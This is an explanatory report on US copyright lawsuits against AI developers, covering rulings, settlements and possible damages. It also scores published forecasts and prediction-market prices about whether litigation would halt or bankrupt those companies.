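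Thomson Reuters made three arguments about market harm, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The simplest was that customers would buy Ross's service instead of Westlaw, and evidence of advertising and departing law firms supported it. Thomson Reuters also argued that it had lost its exclusive ability to train AI tools on its own headnotes. Finally, it argued that it had lost licence fees for training data, noting that Ross had paid a third party after failing to get a licence.

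The argument about licence fees could affect every developer. Judges Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count such fees as harm, but Bibas counted them, and copyright owners in other courts can now cite an appeals decision upholding his order. However, the evidence of direct competition was strong enough that Ross might well have lost without the licensing argument.

Ross's failure to get a licence also shows a weakness in Chhabria's response to the shutdown forecasts. Chhabria expected developers without a fair use defence to buy permission, but an owner may refuse to sell it. Thomson Reuters was building a competing AI product and had little reason to help a rival at any price. Universal and Sony have likewise not licensed their recordings to Suno. A large language model can be trained without the work of any one newspaper or novelist, but a company whose product depends on a single catalogue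 cannot replace it.

### Does the ruling reach generative AI?

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's system "was not a generative AI" because it returned passages from existing decisions and created no new expression. Law360 reported that the court took care to make this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expected plaintiffs to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and had filed a brief for Thomson Reuters, thinks the reasoning does extend to generative AI. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the group's view. The opinion offers some support for it. If a court judges training by the finished product's purpose, a developer cannot win merely by showing that the model learned patterns from the works. It must also explain why people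 use the model for a different purpose than the works. A publisher could argue that readers ask ChatGPT for the news just as lawyers asked Ross for case law.

Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use and had filed a brief for Ross, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had misapplied the *merger doctrine* and done "a disservice to fair use". Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect a way of expressing an idea if the idea can be expressed in only a few ways, since protection would then give the owner a monopoly on the idea itself. The doctrine might apply to headnotes because, for example, there are few short and accurate ways to state the rule about accepting late rent, and Westlaw's guidelines told editors generally to follow the court's own language.

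The merger objection is a reasonable criticism of the decision, but it would rarely help chatbot developers. They trained models on novels, journalism and songs, whose authors had many ways to express the same ideas.

Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed two differences between Ross's case and the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic: Ross's AI did not generate anything, and Ross copied material of fairly low creativity. Generating new text helps OpenAI, because it gives the model many uses unrelated to the originals. But a developer that copied novels starts from a weaker position on creativity than Ross, which lost even though the low creativity of the headnotes counted in its favor.

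Many organisations outside the case expected it to matter for generative AI. According to the briefs listed by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, EFF, library associations and technology trade groups supported Ross. The record companies' association, book publishers, a news publishers' group and film studios including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. supported Thomson Reuters.

The ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, and the main suits against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are in New York and California. Judges there may follow it if they find it persuasive. The ruling may also change. Ross told the court that it would seek a rehearing by all the Third Circuit's active judges and asked for until 3 November to file, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). In its petition, Ross complained that "at every turn, the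 panel asked the wrong question" (reported in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court appears not to have answered by early December. Ross also intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to a statement reported in PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

### The consolidated case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The case with the most money at stake is *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, in federal court in Manhattan. It combines suits by The New York Times, the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, the digital publisher Ziff Davis and others with class actions by book authors. US courts can send related suits from around the country to one judge for the exchange of evidence and pretrial motions. Judge Sidney Stein has this role, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises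 the exchange of evidence.

Different judges decided the Anthropic and Meta cases and reached different conclusions on dilution and piracy. Because the OpenAI cases are consolidated, Judge Stein can rule on fair use for news articles and books together, and the losing side would owe or lose far more than in any single suit.

The Times's request for the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles is still the most extreme remedy sought in any major AI case. But the authors' part of the case may cover only older models. Stein removed references to GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and their successors, leaving GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini, according to a summary in Particle News' *Judge lets authors' download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*. If that limit holds, OpenAI could lose every model covered by the authors' claims and still sell newer ones, which the plaintiffs would have to challenge in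 another suit.

Stein has mostly let the plaintiffs' central claims continue. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reported that he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's output infringes their books, because a reasonable jury could find the two substantially similar. The examples included summaries and an outline for a sequel to George R.R. Martin's series of novels. He thereby accepted that output could infringe without repeating a book word for word, which makes infringement harder to filter. A filter can compare an answer's sentences with protected texts, but a summary can follow a novel's plot without repeating any of its sentences.

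He also let the authors proceed with their claim that OpenAI downloaded books from shadow libraries. That claim does not depend on whether training is fair use, and it resembles the one that led Anthropic to settle for $1.5 billion.

The publishers lost a smaller point in December 2025. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. Ziff Davis argued that by ignoring its file, OpenAI had broken the law against getting around technical protections. In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, Stein rejected that argument, according to Sookman, who called it the first such ruling in an AI copyright case. Unlike a paywall, a robots.txt file doesn't block crawlers. The labels suing Suno and Udio have a better argument about YouTube's "rolling cipher", which at least makes an audio file harder to download.

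### Twenty million chats

The plaintiffs needed records of real conversations to prove that ChatGPT repeats their work to ordinary users. OpenAI normally deletes a chat some time after its user does. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep the logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, who expected deleted chats to disappear. The duty to save new chats ended that September.

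The order in the copyright suit did not interrupt ChatGPT, but it gave people who relied on it for private matters reason to worry about their privacy. Law360 reported that on 5 January 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs to the plaintiffs.

OpenAI used the logs in its own defence. It found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' work in the 20 million chats, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats. For books, OpenAI told Stein that at most 0.00007 per cent of conversation logs repeated text from the plaintiffs' works, usually a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026). In a sample of 20 million, that would be at most 14 chats.

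These numbers weaken the part of the Times's case that had impressed lawyers in early 2024. Judging by the logs, people seldom get the long copies in normal use that the newspaper produced with its own prompts. But the counts are OpenAI's own, and they depend on how much matching text qualifies a chat as a reproduction. A low rate can also mean many copies in a popular product. At one in 830,000, a billion chats would contain about 1,200.

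The numbers matter less for the other claims because they do not measure how often ChatGPT summarises an article well enough to replace it, and they do not cover the copies that OpenAI made for training. The Third Circuit rejected Ross's defence even though Ross's answers reproduced no headnotes. If Stein follows the Third Circuit's reasoning, he will care more about whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers than about how often it quotes them.

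### The motions of September 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) covers the news cases, and the company filed a separate motion against the book authors. The authors asked Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyrights by pirating books and by copying them for training, according to the Authors Guild (2026).

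PPC Land observed that the two sides' accounts barely overlapped. OpenAI emphasised the 24 reproductions, and the publishers emphasised the 10.8 million articles they say it took. Both figures can be accurate, because OpenAI's measures what the public receives and the publishers' measures what the company copied. The dispute is largely about which should decide whether the copying was fair. Ruling on similar facts, Alsup cared mainly about what reached the public, but under the market dilution theory the publishers could win without any verbatim output.

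The publishers opposed OpenAI's motion in October, arguing that the technology companies wanted to be able to copy entire articles freely (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). OpenAI's replies were due on 6 November, and as of March Stein had set no hearing date (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). He appears to have held no hearing and made no ruling by early December 2026. If an appeal then took as long as Ross's, which ended nineteen months after Bibas's second ruling, the case would stay in the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, until at least the second half of 2028.

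#### The US government's brief

The US Justice Department told Stein that developers should not face broad infringement liability for training generative tools on copyrighted texts, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In its last round of briefs, OpenAI quoted 20 statements from outside organisations, including this one. Rijo noted that several of them attacked the market dilution theory. OpenAI has good reason to concentrate on dilution, since it cannot use the chat logs to rebut that theory.

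A judge does not have to follow the government's view in a dispute between private parties. Ross had already pointed the Third Circuit to the Justice Department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). Ross lost soon afterwards. That proves little about Stein's case, because the statement concerned generative tools and Ross's tool was not generative.

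The statement would probably matter more if OpenAI lost, because the public interest is one of the conditions for an injunction. A judge would find it awkward to conclude that withdrawing ChatGPT serves the public when the federal government has argued against broad liability for training it.

### Other claims still pending

The number of suits has grown well beyond the roughly forty of late 2025. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of US cases published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World and dated 19 July 2026, appears to show 128. Most of the suits are small or concern issues other than training. Few plaintiffs have said how much they seek in total, so the table lists the main claims against developers and what would determine the size of an award.

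| Plaintiffs and defendant | Latest known stage | What would set the size of an award |
|---|---|---|
| News publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Summary judgment motions awaiting a ruling | Whether each of 10.8 million articles counts as a work |
| Authors v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Summary judgment motions awaiting a ruling | The number of registered books in a class |
| Concord and other music publishers v. Anthropic | Hearing on fair use set for 15 July 2026 | The number of songs |
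| Universal and Sony v. Suno | Fair use motions proposed for June 2027 | 60,202 recordings in the second suit |
| Disney, Warner Bros. and others v. Midjourney | Before Judge John Kronstadt in July 2026 | The number of films and characters copied |
| Authors and artists v. Google | Hearings on fair use due by September 2026, unless the judge moved the date | Whether the judge certifies a class |
| Artists v. Stability AI | Motions expected in 2026 | The number of registered pictures |
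| Authors v. Nvidia | Motions expected in 2026 | The number of registered books |

In March 2026, Concord's suit was the only one likely to produce a fair use ruling that year, according to the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) gives the expected dates in the Stability AI and Nvidia cases. The law firm expected the main issue in all of these cases to be whether a model helps people create new works or gives them a substitute for the old ones.

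News publishers have also sued Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. Perplexity's position is closer to Ross's than OpenAI's is. Its product is designed to answer questions from other people's pages, so a court could more easily find that it serves a similar purpose to those pages and competes directly with them than it could for a general chatbot.

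### What could still ruin or halt a developer

The news publishers' suit against OpenAI is the likeliest source of a ruinous award, because the minimum alone is so large. Four things would have to happen:

1. Stein or a jury would have to reject the fair use defence for training.
2. The court would have to count the articles separately and find that the publishers had registered most of them in time.
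3. A jury or judge would have to set the award, which could not normally be less than $750 for each article.
4. The Second Circuit would have to uphold the result, and OpenAI would need a bond or some other arrangement to delay payment during the appeal.

How the court counts the articles could matter more than the jury. If it treated each day's edition as one compilation, and an average edition contained 200 articles, the 10.8 million articles would count as 54,000 works.

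| What counts as a work | $750 each | $30,000 each | $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each article (10.8 million) | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| Each edition of 200 articles (54,000) | $40.5 million | $1.62 billion | $8.1 billion |

The maximum damages for wilful infringement if each edition counts as one work equal the minimum damages if each article does. OpenAI could treat $40.5 million as a routine cost, and an award of $1.62 billion would be close to what Anthropic paid. A loss on fair use leads almost automatically to a sum that could threaten the company only if each article counts separately. Samuelson thought Microsoft, which is also a defendant, could survive even very large copyright damages.

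The authors' claim over shadow libraries requires fewer steps, since Stein could reject fair use for the downloads and accept it for training, as Alsup did. In December 2025 the authors asked for access to OpenAI's discussions with its lawyers about pirated books, according to Law360. Those records could help prove wilful infringement. But the Anthropic case suggests that such claims tend to end in settlement, because once a class exists, both sides can estimate the number of books and agree on a price.

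A court order halting OpenAI's models is less likely than a ruinous damages award. OpenAI would first have to lose on fair use. Then either the plaintiffs would have to meet the four conditions for an injunction, or Judge Stein would have to order the models destroyed rather than choose a milder remedy such as filtering, retraining or payment for future use. OpenAI would ask the Second Circuit to suspend either order during an appeal. An order limited to the GPT models named in the suits would also do less damage each year as OpenAI replaces them.

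Smaller companies with one product are more vulnerable to an injunction. A judge who found that Suno's songs or Midjourney's pictures infringe could order the company to stop producing anything like the plaintiffs' works. Midjourney might comply by refusing requests for the studios' characters. If users could still get the characters by describing them without naming them, the studios could ask for a broader order, and Midjourney might have to withdraw the model until it had trained another. The labels could ask for the same kind of order against Suno's v6 if they prove that it inherits the infringement of the earlier models.

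Legal costs could also close one of these companies, as they closed Ross, long before a judge considers remedies. Suno has raised enough money to pay its lawyers for years. Some defendants in the roughly 128 suits probably cannot afford that, and they may settle or close without a ruling that would count as a shutdown.

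## How the forecasts scored

A forecast can be graded only if it names a subject, an outcome and a deadline. Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, published ten predictions for 2024 in Forbes, and two met that standard. One was that Stability AI would shut down, and the other was that at least one US court would rule that generative AI models trained on the internet violate copyright. A year later, in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*, Toews (2024) marked both wrong. Nearly three dozen copyright suits were under way, but none had produced a meaningful ruling. Toews attributed the error to an "overoptimistic assessment of how quickly U.S. courts move".

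People who expected other results also expected them too early. In Battelle Media's *Looking Back at 2024*, a media blogger called a prediction that The New York Times would lose its suit that year "a clear miss" because the suit was still going on. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, published a forecast that cases on fair use would be "well on their way" to the Supreme Court by the end of 2024, but the first appeals ruling on AI training came in September 2026.

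Toews's revised timetable was more accurate. In December 2024 Toews expected decisions within months in the suits against Ross and Nvidia, and a much clearer legal picture by mid-2025. Ross lost in February 2025 and the Anthropic and Meta rulings followed in June, but the Nvidia suit had still not reached its main motions in 2026.

Few of the other forecasts are this easy to grade. The scorecard uses four conventions:

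- A forecast that something "could", "might" or "threatens to" happen counts as too vague, because no outcome can refute it.
- A firm forecast without a date gets a deadline of December 2026. This is harsh on anyone who was thinking of the 2030s, but "stopped dead in its tracks" does not suggest a slow process.
- A forecast that depends on a condition, such as a defeat in court, stays undecided until the condition comes about.
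- A forecast in two parts gets a verdict on each part.

### The scorecard

| Kind of harm | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Calacanis: generative AI gets "stopped dead" | None | ChatGPT and its rivals still running | Wrong |
| Halt | Toews: Stability AI shuts down | End of 2024 | Company outlasted the year | Wrong |
| Halt | The New Republic: copyright threatens a "grinding halt" | None | No halt | Too vague |
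| Halt | Calacanis: 5 or 10% chance that OpenAI loses badly, with injunctions | None | Times suit awaiting a ruling | Undecided |
| Halt | Marinotti: an order to destroy ChatGPT is "extremely unlikely" | None | No order, but the request is still pending | Undecided |
| Temporary halt | Plagiarism Today: models go offline after a total defeat, then return | None | No such defeat | Undecided |
| Bankruptcy | Calacanis: developers "sued into oblivion" | None | Many suits, no leading developer bankrupt | Too vague |
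| Bankruptcy | Gervais: damages "potentially fatal" | None | Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and survived | Too vague |
| Bankruptcy | Estes: OpenAI could lose "its very existence" | None | OpenAI still operating | Too vague |
| Bankruptcy | Marcus: some sellers could fail, but the models survive | None | Models survive | Survival right, failures too vague |
| Any of the three | Andreessen Horowitz: liability will "kill or significantly hamper" AI models | None | Not killed, and no agreed test of "hamper" | Too vague |
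| Constraint | Allyn: a judge could order OpenAI to destroy its dataset | None | No such order | Too vague |
| Constraint | Reuters: suits could create "giant roadblocks" | 2024 | No ruling on training in 2024 | Too vague |
| Constraint | Calacanis: developers might pay owners half to two thirds of revenue | None | No language-model developer known to pay near that | Undecided |
| None | Hughes: copyright "will neither wound nor kill" generative AI | None | Technology thriving, several companies hurt | "Kill" right, "wound" wrong for some companies |
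| None, a court ruling | Toews: a US court rules against generative models | End of 2024 | None by the deadline | Wrong |
| None, a court ruling | Battelle Media: the Times loses | End of 2024 | Suit still running | Wrong |
| None, a court ruling | Nieman Lab: cases well on the way to the Supreme Court | End of 2024 | No trial court had ruled on training a generative model | Wrong |

Both firm forecasts of a halt failed, even though a closure for any reason would have satisfied Toews's. Ross shut down in 2021, before any of the bankruptcy forecasts were made, so its closure does not count in their favor.

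"Too vague" describes a forecast's wording, and a vague forecast can still be a useful warning, as Gervais's was. In July 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* reported that the penalties "could bankrupt the company". After the settlement, the law professor James Grimmelmann said in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) that the payment was "not so big as to threaten Anthropic's viability". Both statements can be true, because Obsolete was describing a possible jury award and Grimmelmann was describing the agreed payment. Obsolete also said that damages would likely exceed a billion dollars, which is easier to check. Anthropic did pay more than that, but in a settlement, not as damages.

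Forecasts that litigation would constrain generative AI were closer to the truth than their scores suggest. Anthropic paid a large sum, Udio removed its downloads and Suno retired its models. If Andreessen Horowitz had predicted that copyright claims would force a well-known generative AI company to withdraw a model by the end of 2026, Suno's case would have proved it right. The firm's actual phrase, "significantly hamper", sets no such threshold, so its supporters can cite Suno while its critics cite the rest of the industry.

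### Two grades for one investor

Calacanis made two forecasts with no deadline, both in 2023 and both about the same kind of company. All-In Predictions, which updated its grades in November 2025, marked "sued into oblivion" right but "stopped dead in its tracks" wrong.

The website grades a restatement of each forecast. It restated "oblivion" as litigation that could "severely threaten the business", so a sufficiently dangerous lawsuit was enough to meet the forecast. It restated "stopped dead" as litigation that "halts or severely constrains" the products, so the litigation had to actually affect them.

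All-In Predictions used the Anthropic case as evidence for both grades. For "oblivion", it cited potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars or more and Anthropic's complaint about pressure to settle. For "stopped dead", it noted that Claude kept running after the settlement and that people were sending ChatGPT between 1 billion and 2.5 billion prompts a day by 2025.

A grader could defend giving both forecasts the same verdict. Taken literally, "oblivion" was wrong too, since by the site's own account nobody had "literally destroyed" any of these companies. But Calacanis's full sentence about products being stopped also mentioned a "YouTube level near death experience", and a grader who accepts that the authors' class action could have ruined Anthropic might mark his forecast right.

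The table marks Calacanis's forecast of "oblivion" as too vague to score because the word could mean ruin, danger or just a crushing number of suits. If it meant only the last, he did well, since *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 138 American suits on 29 August 2026.

All-In Predictions (2025) postponed grading Calacanis's later forecast, which gave OpenAI a 5 or 10 per cent chance of a heavy defeat, until the Times case ends.

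### The $100 million question

Forecasting platforms try to avoid such disputes by writing *resolution criteria*, the rules that decide how a question settles, before anyone answers. Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from volunteers, opened the question closest to this subject on 10 June 2023. *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023) set a $100 million threshold for fines or court-ordered payments to claimants "because of how they used data to train a large AI model", with a deadline of the end of 2025.

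Sixty forecasters gave a median of 10 per cent, and the middle half of their answers lay between 6.1 and 15 per cent. The mean on Metaculus was 15.3 per cent, so a minority thought such an order much more likely than the typical forecaster did.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay fifteen times the threshold. Whether that made the answer Yes depends on how one reads three parts of the question:

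1. *Who decided on the payment.* The question refers to a court that fines a company or orders it to pay. Anthropic and the authors agreed on the sum, and a judge approved it.
2. *When it happened.* According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the approval in September 2025 was only preliminary. Final approval came in July 2026, more than six months after the deadline.
3. *What the payment was for.* Anthropic settled over its pirated library, which concerns how it obtained data and arguably not how it "used data to train".

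On a strict reading, the answer to all three is No. Arguing for Yes would require treating preliminary approval as an order to pay, even if one accepts that Anthropic downloaded the books to train models and that a judge's approval makes a settlement binding.

Forecasters seem to have taken the strict view that the settlement would not count. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), a copy of the original question, opened and closed on 30 October 2025, five weeks after the preliminary approval. Its 104 forecasters put the probability at 15.5 per cent. If they had expected the settlement to count, they would have answered close to 100 per cent. The forecast on the original question had fallen to 4 per cent at some point after mid-July, according to a panel beside Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025).

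The 15.5 per cent does not show a rise from 10, because the one-day copy included forecasts by bots and so had a different crowd. The copy also closed two months before the deadline and records no outcome, so the forecast needs a score under each reading.

### Working out a Brier score

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

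Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. For the 10 per cent forecast, the two readings of the Anthropic settlement give:

- If the answer was No: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
- If the answer was Yes: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

The same forecast is therefore either excellent or terrible. Someone who had answered 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 in both cases.

| Forecast | Score if No | Score if Yes |
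|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.002 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 15.5% | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the gap discourages exaggeration, because the forecaster who gives the accurate probability gets the lowest, and therefore best, average score. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance. Over many such events, a forecaster who says 10 per cent will average 0.09, which is one tenth of 0.81 plus nine tenths of 0.01. A forecaster who says 0 per cent will average 0.10, because one forecast in ten will score a full point. One who says 30 per cent will average 0.13.

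That advantage shows up only over many questions. Events given a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten, so a single outcome would not prove the Metaculus forecasters right or wrong to say 10 per cent. Calacanis's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent will score between 0.81 and 0.90 if OpenAI loses the Times case and the court imposes injunctions, and 0.01 or less otherwise, but neither score will be strong evidence of how good the estimate was.

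### Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that ranks its users by Brier score. On 1 August 2025, two weeks after Alsup certified the authors' class, it asked whether the parties would announce a settlement of the piracy claims before the 1 December trial date. Under the rules in Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), an announced settlement counted whether or not a judge later approved it. The question therefore avoided the doubt about the Metaculus question, and it closed as Yes on 26 August.

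The crowd's last forecast was 25 per cent, which scored 0.56, worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have. Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit to overturn the class certification at the time, and forecasters may have expected the company to wait for a ruling.

Only 11 people answered the question, making 19 forecasts in total. Older questions on the site typically attract 155 forecasters and 461 forecasts, and the site did not produce an accuracy profile for this one because it had too few participants. The sample is too small to conclude that forecasters in general failed to foresee the settlement.

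The site's questions about a halt attracted more interest. Good Judgment Open's *In NY Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI, will a federal court issue any injunctive* (2024) concerned whether, before 1 March 2025, the newspaper would win any injunction or restraining order over training. The final forecast from 53 participants was 7 per cent. No order came, so the forecast scored 0.005.

Good Judgment Open's *In NY Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI, will a federal court issue any injunctive* (2025) extended the deadline to 1 January 2026, and the crowd put the chance of an injunction at 20 per cent. Again no injunction came, and the score was 0.04. The question's ten-month window was only two months longer than the original's, so the crowd evidently thought the risk was growing, but the judge was still more than a year from ruling on fair use.

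The question could have resolved Yes without ChatGPT shutting down. An order that OpenAI stop training future models on Times articles would have counted, and so would an order that a higher court immediately suspended. These low probabilities were therefore, if anything, too high as estimates of the chance of a shutdown.

Good Judgment Open also publishes each participant's *relative Brier score*, which is that person's score minus the crowd's. The site adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and a negative relative score is better than the crowd's. The leader on the 2024 injunction question had −0.058, because the crowd was already nearly right and left little room for improvement. The leader on the Anthropic settlement question had −1.17, so at least one participant had seen the settlement coming.

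### Manifold and Kalshi on the Times lawsuit

Manifold is a prediction market where people trade mostly with play money. A share pays a fixed amount if an event happens, so traders who price it at 54 per cent of that amount think the event has a 54 per cent chance.

Toews's court forecast was priced at 54 per cent in Manifold's *U.S. court rule that generative AI models trained on the internet*, a market with 49 traders. Its creator promised to follow the grade Toews gave the forecast at the end of 2024. Toews wrote "Wrong", which settles the market as No and gives the 54 per cent price a score of 0.29.

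Letting the forecaster decide whether a forecast came true works only if the forecaster is honest, as Toews was. It also left traders unsure what would count. Toews had predicted both a ruling against a model and that the issue would start moving towards the Supreme Court, and one trader asked whether the ruling alone would be enough.

The forecast would have failed even with a later deadline. As of July 2026, the law professor Jorge Contreras's tally of American decisions on fair use and AI training listed the cases against Ross, Anthropic and Meta (Contreras, 2026). None of those decisions held a developer liable for training a generative model. In Contreras's summary, training is "usually not fair use" under the Meta ruling, and the company won because of "poor lawyering". The ruling therefore matched predictions that a judge would call most training illegal, but not predictions that a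 judge would hold a developer liable for it.

Manifold traders gave very different odds on the Times suit depending on what counted as winning. *Will the New York Times (NYT) achieve a favorable outcome* counted a court victory on any major claim, or a settlement with money or other concessions. *Will the New York Times win a case against OpenAI/Microsoft* also counted a settlement, but only before the end of 2025. *Which of these outcomes of the NYT vs. OpenAI lawsuit will occur?* treated a payment and the deletion of a model as separate outcomes.

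Kalshi, an American real-money exchange, has a contract on whether a court will find by the end of 2027 that OpenAI infringed The New York Times's copyright. ClearMarket's *Will The New York Times win its lawsuit against OpenAI?* (2026) recorded the contract's price on 3 June 2026. The contract's rules are broader than its title, and it also pays out if a court finds OpenAI liable on "any of the counts alleged by the Times". Yes would therefore pay out even if OpenAI won on fair use but lost on a minor claim about copyright notices.

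| Outcome for The New York Times | Market | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any "favorable outcome", including a settlement | Manifold | 78% |
| Liability on any count by the end of 2027 | Kalshi, in ClearMarket | 57% |
| Court win or settlement by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 46% |
| At least $1 in damages from a court | Manifold | 40% |
| At least $1 billion in damages from a court | Manifold | 5% |
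| A court orders GPT-4 deleted | Manifold | 4% |

The prices come from different dates, so the order of the rows is only approximate, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large for the dates to explain. If a journalist had reported that traders gave the Times a 78 per cent chance of success, readers who remembered the headlines about wiping ChatGPT might have taken this as the probability of a shutdown. Traders considered the destruction of GPT-4 about one twentieth as likely.

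Other markets on extreme outcomes had similarly low probabilities. Manifold's *Will the NYT get at least one billion dollars from Microsoft/OpenAI* stood at 4 per cent for a payment before 2026, even though a settlement of that size would have counted. Manifold's *Will a US entity force OpenAI to delete any mainline GPT models* stood at 7 per cent for an order by the end of 2025. Its 2026 equivalent stood at 13 per cent with nine traders, and no order had been issued by early December.

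Here are the questions whose deadlines have passed, or whose rules already settle the answer:

| Question | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open: Anthropic and the authors announce a settlement | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Good Judgment Open: injunction for the Times before March 2025 | 7% | No | 0.005 |
| Good Judgment Open: injunction for the Times before 2026 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
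| Manifold: a US court rules against generative models in 2024 | 54% | No | 0.29 |
| Manifold: the Times wins or settles by the end of 2025 | 46% | No | 0.21 |
| Manifold: the Times gets $1 billion before 2026 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Manifold: US order to delete a GPT model by the end of 2025 | 7% | No | 0.005 |

Forecasters did well on the questions about catastrophe and badly on those about ordinary legal events. They expected a court to rule sooner than it did, and the small group that made forecasts about Anthropic did not expect it to settle so quickly. Each score uses a single recorded forecast, and the dates of the Manifold prices are uncertain. The dates matter because a forecast from a question's last week is usually much easier to get right than one from its first.

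### Small crowds and unclear rules

Prices in a small market can be inconsistent. In the Manifold market on the Times suit, traders gave a settlement a 44 per cent chance and a settlement of more than $10 million a 53 per cent chance. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because every settlement above $10 million is also a settlement. A trader could profit by buying the cheaper share and selling the more expensive one, but few people bother when the market uses play money.

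The markets on deleting models had the same fault. A list beside Manifold's 2026 question showed a 3 per cent chance that any US authority would force OpenAI to delete a GPT model by the end of 2025, and a 5 per cent chance that the FTC would. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because the FTC is a US authority. Differences of two or three points between such prices therefore mean nothing, which matters when the dispute is over whether the probability of a shutdown was 3 per cent or 7.

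A few people can also move a price a long way. Manifold's copy of the Times market with 210 traders gave a 68 per cent chance that the case, including all appeals, would be over by the end of 2025. The copy with 211 traders, presumably the later one, gave 5 per cent. The case was still in its first court in December 2026, so the forecast scores 0.46 or 0.003 depending on the copy.

Some questions drew very few forecasters. Five people answered Metaculus' question on Disney's suit against Midjourney, giving 33 per cent to a settlement and 20 per cent to a win of at least $50 million. Manifold's *Will the New York Times v. OpenAI suit cause a setback*, which was about harm to AI safety, had four traders and a price of 16 per cent. Real-money trading was also thin. By June 2026 about $30,000 had been traded on the Kalshi contract, only $13 of it in the previous day. Solflare's *New York Times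 wins OpenAI lawsuit?* showed the same contract at 61 per cent, but a four-point difference in so quiet a market may reflect one person's trade.

More forecasters would not have fixed badly drafted rules, and settlements caused the most trouble. On Good Judgment Open, Anthropic's settlement made the answer Yes before any judge had seen the deal. In Manifold's *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages*, which stood at 3 per cent, the creator said that the same $1.5 billion deal counted as No because no court had imposed the payment. One trader thought there should have been a market that resolved Yes on the news, and asked whether one existed. Under the rules of Manifold's *Which of the following lawsuits will prevail against OpenAI?*, a settlement cancels the question. Holders of Yes on the Kalshi contract would get nothing if the Times settled before a finding of liability, even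 for billions.

The creator of the Manifold market on suits against OpenAI changed its rules halfway through. When the plaintiffs in the first big privacy class action withdrew their complaint in September 2023, the creator resolved that answer as No. The creator then decided that the withdrawal had probably followed a private settlement and called the No resolution "suboptimal". The creator rewrote the rules so that any later withdrawal would cancel the question, but left the original No in place.

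Deletion raised a different difficulty, because traders disagreed about what would count. On the market for 2025, the creator and a trader agreed that an order to stop selling access to a model would not count, nor would OpenAI's decision to withdraw a model after a threatening letter from the FTC. Another trader argued that having to retrain a model without copyrighted material "amounts to deletion". Depending on the definition, the answer could have been No even if a court order had taken ChatGPT offline, or Yes even if a company had kept its product running throughout.

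Platforms can also annul a question, which leaves its forecasts unscored. Metaculus did this with *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10^26 operations in training. Its 31 forecasters had put the probability at 90 per cent.

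## Why litigation did not shut the leading developers down

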